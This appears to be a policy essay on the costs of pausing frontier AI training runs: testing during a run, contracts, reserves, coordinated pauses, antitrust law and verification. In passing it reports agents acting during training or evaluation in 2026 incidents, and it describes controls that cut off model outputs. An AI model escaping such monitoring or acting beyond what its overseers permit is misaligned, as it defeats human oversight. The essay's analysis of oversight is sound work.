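| | Run stopped, chips idle | Run stopped, chips redeployed | Run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that finds nothing | $30 million | $22 million | $0.6 million |
| One test that finds danger | $30 million | $22 million | $31 million |
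| Six tests that find nothing | $180 million | $130 million | $4 million |
| Delay from six tests | 30 days | 30 days | None |

The $31 million figure assumes that the developer discards the five days of training since the checkpoint. Even so, continuing costs less in computing on average unless the test has more than a 70% chance of finding danger. Continuing also avoids the delay, and five days without the new model cost nearly $70 million in revenue in the earlier example.

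A thorough test may cost more than $0.6 million. A half-trained model can seem weaker than it is, so in its 2023 policy Anthropic promised to fine-tune such models before testing them. If the developer spends 1% of the run's compute on drawing out the model's abilities, as Anthropic once did, each test costs about $6 million, which is still only a fifth of the cost of five idle days.

The drawback is that the model becomes more capable during the test. This matters little in pretraining if the cluster is secure, because the model only predicts text. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model takes actions. Several of the 2026 incidents involved agents operating during training or evaluation. A developer that already suspects such behaviour has good reason to stop the run before testing.

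### A margin before the threshold

Testing alongside the run is safe only if the warning comes well before the danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this by setting its tests to trigger early. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing, and required a test after every fourfold increase. It aimed for a safety margin of sixfold. The reasoning is:

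margin needed = growth between tests × growth during the test

With a fourfold interval, a sixfold margin leaves room for the model's effective compute to grow by half while the test is under way.

Suppose the 100-day run ends with eight times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. It reaches four times on day 50 and six times on day 75, so the developer has 25 days to finish the test that starts on day 50, which is more than enough for a five-day test.

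More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for a test at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary. In this example, the first test would fall on day 25 and effective compute would grow by another 20% before the result came in, so a margin of 2.4 would be enough.

These margins work only if dangerous abilities appear gradually. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change over a threefold increase or less, a change that a fourfold interval might miss.

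Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 and asked its teams for informal estimates instead. It said the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. That problem is real, but a developer without a number has a harder time showing that it's safe to keep training during a test.

A wide margin also causes false alarms. If each of six tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the run is about 26%. Anthropic's 2023 procedure required a developer without the next level of safeguards to pause and analyse the result. If the test proved too cautious, the developer had to write new tests and update the policy, with board approval, before resuming. If that took two weeks and cost $38 million, as in the earlier redeployment example, the expected cost would be about $10 million a run.

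That may be worth accepting to avoid the alternative. If a model had already passed the next danger level during training, the 2023 policy required staff to lock down the weights at once, and senior managers then had to decide whether to delete them.

### Planned decision points and smaller runs

A developer can also decide in advance where the run will stop unless someone approves the next stage. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development.

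A planned stop costs less than an unplanned one because everyone knows the date in advance. Engineers can line up other work for the chips, and nobody has to make the unpopular decision to interrupt a run that is going well. The switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a convenient time to stop, since engineers have to set up new software and training environments then anyway.

A planned week of review still delays the model by a week. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. A decision point can also become a formality. If managers have already committed chips to the next stage and told customers when to expect the model, reviewers will find it almost as hard to say no as in the middle of a run.

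Smaller runs let the developer find some problems before there is much to lose. OpenAI used smaller-scale training and tests to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards while its largest planned run was on hold in August 2026, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

A trial run that uses 5% of the full run's computing costs $30 million in this example. If it reveals a problem that would otherwise have made the developer abandon the full run halfway, it saves $300 million. Counting only computing costs, the trial is worthwhile if it has at least a 10% chance of revealing such a problem. Developers run many small experiments anyway, so the extra cost may be less than $30 million.

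The trial also takes five days on the whole cluster, or 100 days on a twentieth of it, and it can't reveal an ability that appears only at full scale.

### A queue of other work

A stop costs less if the developer has other work ready for the cluster. If the changeover takes three days and the developer then redeploys 70% of the capacity, a two-week stop costs $38 million. If engineers have already packaged and tested the replacement jobs, and the changeover takes half a day, the cost falls to $27 million. The saving of about $10.5 million is the same for any stop of three days or longer.

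Keeping the queue ready might occupy ten engineers, who would cost about $12 million a year at Anthropic's average spending per employee. At that cost, the faster changeover would pay for itself if there were slightly more than one stop a year. If the queue also raised the redeployed share from 70% to 90%, it would save another $16 million during a two-week stop, and one such stop a year would cover the cost of the engineers.

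Researchers short of chips run their best experiments as soon as they can, so the ones left in the queue are likely to be less valuable than the assumption of equal value implies. Queued jobs also stop working as the company's software changes, so someone has to keep testing them.

The halting condition must allow the queued work, too. A queue full of reinforcement-learning jobs would have been useless during OpenAI's July shutdown.

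A drill would reveal most of these problems. Pausing the whole cluster for an hour costs $250,000 and lets engineers check that the checkpoint loads and the replacement jobs start. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to document and test its procedure for pausing training, and OpenAI's framework from the same year provided for safety drills.

### Security isolation built before the run

A hold lasts until the developer has investigated the problem, built any missing safeguards and had them checked. The developer can build those safeguards before the run. In 2026, OpenAI did much of this work afterwards, while many of its jobs were on hold.

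Suppose building missing safeguards would add four weeks to a hold. With 70% of the chips doing other work, those four weeks would cost $50 million in computing and about $380 million in late revenue. A developer that built the same safeguards during the previous run would still pay for the engineers and equipment but would avoid the wait.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards at the Critical level during development, which gave the company a reason to build them early. A developer that waits for the test result before starting on those safeguards will almost certainly face a long pause.

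Anthropic has tried doing security work before training begins. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It still had to delay pretraining, so it hadn't started this work early enough to avoid all of the cost, but it had no half-trained model becoming outdated in the meantime.

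Isolation slows everyday research, even if the developer never has to halt. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and cuts entire clusters off from the internet. Isolation also can't guarantee that the developer won't have to stop, since OpenAI paused in September after it had tightened its research environments.

Better controls can at least limit how much work a stop interrupts. OpenAI has built a system that can cut off the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each job to shut itself down (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It also recommends monitoring that can automatically pause an affected run (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Such controls save money mainly if staff can stop one job instead of a service that hundreds of jobs share. Stopping faster saves little, since half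 an hour of the whole cluster costs only $125,000.

### Rights to write into a compute contract

A developer could make a take-or-pay contract less strict by negotiating a right to defer delivery, resell its capacity or take the unused time later. Public compute contracts don't appear to give buyers any of these rights, so the prices of these rights are unknown, but they can be roughly estimated.

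A deferral right would let the developer suspend delivery and fees for two weeks and add two weeks to the end of the contract. If the supplier re-rented the 100,000 chips immediately at $2.00 an hour, it would lose $17 million. If it found no other customer, it would lose $84 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the developer uses the right:

yearly fee = chance of use × supplier's loss

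The fee is then between $1.7 million and $8.4 million, or at most 0.4% of the $2.2 billion yearly rent. It could be lower, because the supplier would collect two more weeks' rent at the end of the contract.

Real suppliers would probably ask for more. An incident at one developer might lead several to stop at once, just when the supplier needed someone to take the chips. A developer could also claim a safety reason to escape an expensive contract when rents fell. To prevent this, the contract could require a notice from an outside reviewer and limit deferrals to, say, 30 days a year. The supplier's lenders would also have to agree, and they are more likely to accept a two-week deferral than a year-long one.

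Deferral is most useful before a cluster arrives, because the supplier can offer it to another customer before anyone has installed software or moved data. Once the developer is using the chips, a right to resell them may be easier to get than a deferral. The supplier still receives its full fee, and the developer collects whatever the new tenant pays. The supplier would mainly want to approve the tenant and protect its own sales. If the developer found a tenant immediately at $2.00 an hour, it would recover $67 million of its $84 million bill, but few tenants want a cluster for only two weeks.

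The most likely renter of a whole frontier cluster is another AI developer. If a rival with 500,000 chips rented all 100,000 of the halted developer's chips for two weeks, it would have 20% more computing power, equal to nearly three extra days on its own chips. The rent would lower the developer's costs, but the deal would also speed up its rival. If the rival used the chips to train a similar model, the halt would have moved the danger to another company.

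The developer could refuse tenants that train frontier models, but would then attract fewer bidders and get a lower price. A deferral gives it even less control, because the supplier chooses the next customer.

A right to take the time later avoids this problem only if the supplier leaves the chips idle, and the supplier has every reason not to. Such a right may still be easier to grant than it sounds. Two weeks of 100,000 chips, spread over a year, equals about 3,800 extra chips, or 4% of the cluster. That is within the range that experienced suppliers already hold back as spares. The developer couldn't quickly make up lost time on a large run with so few extra chips, but it could use them for experiments.

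### Cash for a pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay before release, if necessary. Its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause, so some revenue would continue. The policy did not specify a sum or a length of pause, so outsiders could not have checked whether Anthropic was keeping the promise.

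The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't contain the clause, and its list of changes doesn't mention the removal. Anthropic may have removed the clause in October 2024, when it says it changed a number of its "procedural commitments", which included the clause, or in the complete rewrite of February 2026. The current policy makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for giving the policy enough resources and checking major contracts against it. That officer could in principle object to a contract that made a pause unaffordable, but the policy doesn't mention this.

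A more useful promise would state how long a pause the company could afford. The developer in the earlier budget example needs $1.6 billion to reach release, plus a reserve of $400 million for each month of pause. The last column assumes it borrows the reserve at 10% and earns 4% on it.

| Length of pause | Reserve | Yearly cost of holding it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $0.2 billion | $12 million |
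| Three months | $1.2 billion | $72 million |
| Six months | $2.4 billion | $144 million |
| One year | $4.8 billion | $288 million |

That developer's $4 billion in cash would cover a six-month pause but not a longer one. Holding enough cash for a six-month pause costs more each year than leaving the cluster idle for two weeks. A credit line would be cheaper, but a lender might refuse to pay out after a safety incident, which is when the developer would need the money.

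A reserve can also disappear gradually. A company with billions in the bank and too few chips will be tempted to buy more, which lowers its cash and raises its fees. A public rule setting a minimum balance would make this harder to do unnoticed.

A shortage of cash is unlikely to force Anthropic to end a pause of a few months. If its unavoidable computing payments were spread evenly over the decade, the cash it held in June 2026 would cover about three years of them, even without the proceeds of its November listing. Some of that money may already have other uses.

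### Release dates and staff pay

A developer that hasn't promised investors a release date has less to explain if it stops a training run. OpenAI, for example, never published a date for Astra. But business customers plan ahead and may prefer a supplier that tells them when its next model will arrive. Analysts can still guess at a date, and the company can disappoint investors by missing it. Scripps News reports that Anthropic, whose chief executive has admitted to "costly delays", faces pressure to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations.

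A promise can instead give managers a reason to finish safeguards. In *UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic advised developers to build safety requirements into their product plans, so that teams know that missing a safety deadline could delay training and releases. Anthropic's own security and testing teams had to hire quickly to keep up.

Bonuses can also give staff a reason to keep a run going. Suppose each of 200 people working on a run will receive $240,000 when the model is released. Together they would lose $48 million if the run were abandoned, and some of them will be interpreting the tests. The developer could instead pay a fixed bonus for completing each stage and its review, whatever the reviewers decide, though staff would then have less incentive to finish on time.

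Even if a developer changed the bonuses, shares would remain a larger incentive, because a successful model can raise their value. Shares made up about 70% of Anthropic's spending on staff in the first half of 2026. The developer could pay mostly cash to the few people who decide whether to stop a run, though they might still hold shares from earlier years.

### Who decides to stop

Drug companies face a similar conflict when they test their own products. Many appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review results during a clinical trial. Companies have used them since the 1960s, according to RAPS's *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*. Morgan Lewis's *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that the committee works independently of the trial team and sees unblinded data, which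 reveal the treatment each patient received. It advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial.

Trials also need rules for repeated tests. If researchers check for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% standard of evidence each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Committees therefore agree on stricter limits before the trial starts. Under one common rule, O'Brien–Fleming, a trial stops at the first of five checks only if a difference that large would occur by chance in no more than about one in 200,000 trials, but by the last check the limit is about one in 24.

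An AI developer could copy this arrangement with different numerical limits. It would agree on the halting condition with outside experts before the run, send the test results to them and its managers at the same time, and publish its reasons if it rejected the experts' advice. The O'Brien–Fleming limits suit a trial in which stopping too early could leave doctors unsure whether a drug works. A false alarm about a dangerous capability might delay a training run by two weeks, while missing a real danger might do far more harm, so the developer would want to stop on weaker evidence. Errors in AI tests also come largely from badly chosen tasks or hidden abilities, which these statistics don't measure.

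A drug trial's data monitoring committee has limited power. The company convenes it, and its main responsibility is to make recommendations, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). American rules require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). But a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell its product, so ignoring the committee could put the whole investment at risk. An AI developer faces no equivalent check in most countries.

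It's also harder to keep interim results from staff in AI training than in a drug trial. Most of a drug company's staff don't have to know which treatment is doing better, but engineers have to watch a model's progress every day to keep the training run working. And a trial that stops early often has its result, whereas someone has to decide when a halted training run can resume.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have some oversight from people who don't manage the schedule day to day. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either happens. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report and any resulting development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the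 argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

A critical reply to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* expresses doubt that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The trust has since gained the right to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports, but it still can't stop a run. An independent body with the power to stop runs would make a developer less likely to break its promise, but it might also stop more runs than necessary, since its members would not bear the cost.

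### Whether a cheap pause is an empty one

Critics could object that these measures defeat the purpose of a pause. If the chips stay busy, the investors stay calm and the release is barely late, the developer may have given up nothing. Such a pause would also be less convincing as the signal of seriousness that Williams and Freund had in mind.

A pause improves safety by stopping the training run, and the developer's losses don't add to that benefit. Leaving 100,000 chips idle is no safer than using them to test safeguards. A lower cost also lets the developer pause on weaker evidence. Leaving the chips idle for two weeks costs $84 million, which would cover the computing costs of three two-week pauses if the developer had other work queued for them.

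The objection is right about some cheap pauses. A pause achieves little if the developer uses the chips to train a nearly identical model or rents them to a rival that does. A developer might also routinely make short, painless stops and still refuse the long one that its policy requires. Outsiders could judge a pause better if the developer published what it stopped, how it used the chips and what evidence it required before resuming. OpenAI did part of this by giving figures on the chips it moved away from Astra.

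Even with these measures, most pauses would still be expensive. In the earlier example, a two-week delay loses about $115 million in revenue, net of the expense of serving customers. The idle cluster brings the total to $199 million, and a prepared queue reduces that only to $142 million. The developer can shorten the delay by testing during the run and building safeguards early, but it can't control what its competitors do once it stops. When OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November, it cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

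## What rivals and governments can do to make stopping cheaper

A developer that halts a training run while its rivals continue risks losing customers to them. This risk is smaller in a coordinated pause, where several developers stop under common terms. Their chips still go unused, though, and their half-trained models still become outdated.

### How much a coordinated pause saves

The table uses the earlier example of a developer that earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add $5 billion. The developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, and it pauses a 100,000-chip run for two weeks.

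| Loss from a two-week pause | Stops alone | All rivals stop too | Rivals stop, outsiders continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity loss | $25 million | $63 million | $63 million |
| New model arrives late | $115 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Customers leave for three months | $75 million | None | $15 million |
| Total | $215 million | $75 million | $90 million |

A developer that stops alone has to release its next model on time to keep up, so the delayed model is on sale for two fewer weeks. If everyone stops, the next model can also slip by two weeks, and the developer loses only the interest on late revenue. The example also assumes that a developer stopping alone loses 1% of its customers' spending, and that in a coordinated pause outsiders would win a fifth of that.

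Capacity loss is higher in a coordinated pause because several developers need other work or tenants for their chips at the same time. In the table, a lone developer is assumed to move 70% of its chips to equally valuable work, while each developer in a coordinated pause is assumed to move 50% of its chips to work that is half as valuable. Take-or-pay fees are the same in both cases.

When customers leave a halted developer for a rival, the rival gains what the developer loses. A government would therefore greatly overestimate the cost of a coordinated pause if it added up what each developer would lose by pausing alone.

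A half-trained model becomes outdated more slowly if research slows across the industry. If a coordinated pause halved the rate at which algorithms improve, a run stopped halfway would stay worth finishing for about 15 months instead of eight. But an agreement that covered only the largest runs would still allow the small experiments through which researchers develop many new methods.

The longer a pause lasts, the more developers have to join it. A two-week pause might require only the few companies at the frontier. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so their developers could catch up during a four-month pause unless they joined it too.

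### How Alaga and Schuett's scheme works

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a test, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, which stop work on anything similar. Researchers investigate the capability and add safeguards, and the developers resume once their models meet safety standards set in advance.

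Suppose developer A finds that its half-trained model can break into a company network without help. A stops its run, and so do B and C, which are training models of about the same size. D's model is much weaker, so D continues. Three weeks later, A's engineers have a safeguard that works, and A, B and C each resume after showing that their own model is safe with the safeguard in place.

The developers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a similar model. They could compare training compute, or let developer B continue if its model passes the test that developer A's failed. A's notice to B is also sensitive, because saying which capability appeared and at what scale reveals how A's run is going.

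A developer that reports a failure loses less if the report also stops its rivals than if it pauses alone. But a developer that had fallen behind could abuse this arrangement by reporting a doubtful result to stop the leaders.

False alarms also become more common. In the earlier example, six tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gave a 26% chance of at least one false alarm during a run. If five developers each run six such tests and any failure stops them all, the chance that a false alarm stops everyone is 79%. Requiring a second independent test to confirm the failure before the other developers have to stop would cut that chance to 7%, but they would keep training while the second test ran.

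Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | What makes a developer stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Developers can ignore it |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | Most likely to break competition law |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every member's models | One failure still limits rivals' output |
| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and a pause | A government has to pass and enforce it |

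Public pressure achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed the institute's open letter but no developer paused.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially in competition law. One practical obstacle has since grown. The scheme depends on clear test results, which Anthropic's tests often no longer produced by 2026.

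### When an agreement to stop breaks American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause looks much like one.

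The wording of an agreement between AI companies could matter a great deal in court. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second far more favorably, but that promise doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to rely on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the danger falls largely on outsiders. The developers could still face years of litigation and owe customers triple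 their proven losses.

Some specialists are less worried about antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies weakened their position by speaking of a slowdown when they could have proposed common safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

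Developers asked for more certainty about antitrust law in 2026. Amodei wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a much broader request for Congress and regulators to allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. He may be right, since discussing safety is far easier to defend than agreeing to stop.

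Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department's antitrust chief was more open, saying that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The department can also review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. That would give a developer some reassurance, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

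Existing protections cover only part of the problem. A 2014 policy statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats but doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that the agencies could issue new guidance promising rule-of-reason treatment for good-faith safety research. As of early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have exempted a coordinated pause.

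### When it breaks European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $5 billion for the developer in the example.

Good intentions don't necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce overcapacity by cutting their industry's capacity by about a quarter. The processors presented the plan as a rescue for a struggling industry, but the court held that its object was to restrict competition.

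In a later case, about technology, carmakers that had worked together on cleaning diesel exhaust agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021, though the agreement didn't fix prices. A joint safety pause would also be an agreement between competitors about how fast to develop a product, though its purpose is far better.

Article 101 exempts an agreement that contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. A two-week pause triggered by a failed test and ended by an independent reviewer might qualify. Companies would find it harder to show that each month of an open-ended slowdown was necessary.

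Companies normally judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so they don't need to apply for a waiver. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance, but there seems to be no public guidance on an AI training pause.

### How a developer could check that others have stopped

A developer would need to know that its rival's halted run wasn't continuing on other chips and that nobody was training a copy of the checkpoint. It would also need to know what work had replaced the run and whether the rival had undisclosed clusters.

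Outsiders have little way to tell whether a developer has stopped training. Satellites show data centres, and power companies know how much electricity they use. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example draws about 125 megawatts during training, but chips serving customers also use a lot of power, so a meter can't reliably distinguish the two. The developer could prove that it had stopped by switching off the whole cluster, but a two-week pause would then cost $84 million instead of $25 million.

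People inside the company can check that training has stopped much more cheaply. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. They could read the scheduler's logs and question engineers. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. At Anthropic's average staff cost, six people would cost less than $300,000 for two weeks, compared with the extra $59 million for leaving the chips idle.

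Thezvi writes that developers are giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Rivals also have to rely on what evaluators are allowed to publish. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's October findings for commercial reasons.

Evaluators could check the saved model with a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would give them the hash when it stops training, and they would compare it with the file's hash when training resumes. A match would show that the run is restarting from the same checkpoint, but it wouldn't rule out that someone had trained a copy.

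To rule that out, evaluators would have to account for the developer's other chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even if evaluators accounted for 94% of them, the rest could support a 100,000-chip run.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more demanding method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record the weights they were processing, and developers would keep a detailed record of training. Inspectors would then check the recorded weights against the training record. They would also have to track the chips from the factory onward. No frontier developer appears to have such a system in regular use.

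Embedded evaluators with good access could probably detect a large American training run that continued during a pause, because many employees would know about it. Checking a foreign developer is much harder if its government refuses inspectors.

### What the proposals of 2026 require

No initiative in place by early December 2026 required anyone to stop a run. Some of the proposed laws would.

| Initiative | What it provides | Does it require anyone to stop a run? |
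|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | A request for tools to slow AI development | No |
| Amodei's essay, September | Embedded evaluators, common standards, talks between countries | No |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | No, and it is voluntary |
| US-China dialogue, from September | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
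| Amodei's outline of a law, November | Power for regulators to block training | Only if it becomes law |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Proof of safeguards before crossing a capability threshold | No, and enforcement is undecided |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban on superintelligent AI | Only if it becomes law |

The letter's signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Dean Ball, who signed it, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still faster than today's, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees also signed, and that Altman said the company might have to pace development.

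In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators at OpenAI too. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model this way costs revenue without stopping its training.

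Mark Zuckerberg didn't endorse the proposal. According to Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This argument is more convincing when the customers themselves are at risk than when the victims have no dealings with the developer.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models during training, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method. The companies agreed to fix problems that the checks reveal, but the published terms don't require them to stop training in the meantime.

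The United States and China agreed in September to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for incidents. The agreement did not specify when the channel would start or which incidents would qualify, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

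The analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The channel could eventually carry notices like those in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but a government that received one wouldn't have to stop anything.

Amodei went further in his November essay, where, according to Diario TI, he calls for regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety. He also recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research, and would make that wait compulsory.

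Amodei still calls pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". In an essay from earlier in the year, quoted by Felstead, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The two statements are consistent if he meant that such an agreement was unachievable, or if he objects only to stopping all development.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και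 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*. A rival could therefore dispute whether a model had reached a limit.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A law on AI development should have a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, according to Punto Informatico, but President Trump, who has already rejected a slowdown, could veto it.

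### What a legal duty to halt could add

A law could require every developer above a certain size to halt when a model crosses a danger threshold. No covered developer would then have to rely on its rivals' promises. Felstead adds that the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because developers that halt to obey a law aren't conspiring.

The law would need a sensible definition of size. Computing is easy to measure, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computing and fall below the threshold. A law could lower the threshold over time or add a capability test.

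It would also need penalties large enough to deter a developer:

minimum fine = gain from continuing ÷ chance of a fine

If continuing a run is worth $300 million to a developer and a fine is 50% likely, the fine has to exceed $600 million to deter the developer. A fixed maximum can't be high enough for every case, so the penalty should depend on what the developer gained. Ignoring a year-long hold might gain a developer tens of billions of dollars, and a fine twice that size could be impossible to collect.

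Regulators could ban the sale or use of any model trained in breach of the law, so that developers would not gain from the breach. In a small precedent, the FTC made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models in 2021 after alleging that it had misled users. Regulators would have to act before the developer used the model to build others, or else trace those models too.

A halting law could also specify who pays for reserved chips after an ordered stop, since a force majeure clause might not. If the law suspended the developer's fees, the cloud company would lose as much as it would under a deferral right, between $17 million and $84 million for two weeks in the earlier example.

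The law should therefore suspend fees only for chips that the developer can't use for anything else. In the example, that is 30% of the cluster, or $25 million. Cloud companies and their lenders could probably absorb the lost fees for two weeks, but they might need a government guarantee for a year-long hold.

The same law could protect the developer from customers who sue because a promised model is late, without protecting it from lawsuits by people its models harm. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation should not remove ordinary liability, and thezvi agrees.

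### Compensation and insurance

A government could make an ordered halt easier to accept by paying part of the cost. If it paid 80% of a $300 million loss, the developer would lose only $60 million. But the developer would then have less reason to avoid the halt.

Suppose a halt would cost a developer $300 million, and $50 million of safeguards would cut the chance of one from 30% to 10%. Without compensation, the safeguards would save the developer an expected $60 million, so it would buy them. If the government covered 80% of the loss, the safeguards would save the developer only $12 million, so it would not buy them. Taxpayers would then be compensating the developer for a risk it chose not to reduce.

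Governments face a similar problem with animal disease. Britain compensates poultry farmers for healthy birds it culls during a bird-flu outbreak, but not for birds already sick, which rewards early reporting. Since the end of 2024, American farms that have had an outbreak must pass a biosecurity audit before receiving compensation for another.

An AI scheme could follow the same principles by paying only developers that had adequate safeguards and reported the danger promptly, and by leaving them with a substantial share of the loss. Developers that had to stop because of a rival's finding have a stronger claim to compensation, since they didn't create the danger. But if the developer that reported the danger got nothing, it might hide the next one it found.

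The industry could fund these payments itself. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance a year of triggering a coordinated pause that costs each of the others $75 million. Full compensation would average about $150 million a year, or $30 million per developer. Requiring developers with more failures to contribute more would encourage prevention, but it could also discourage them from reporting failures.

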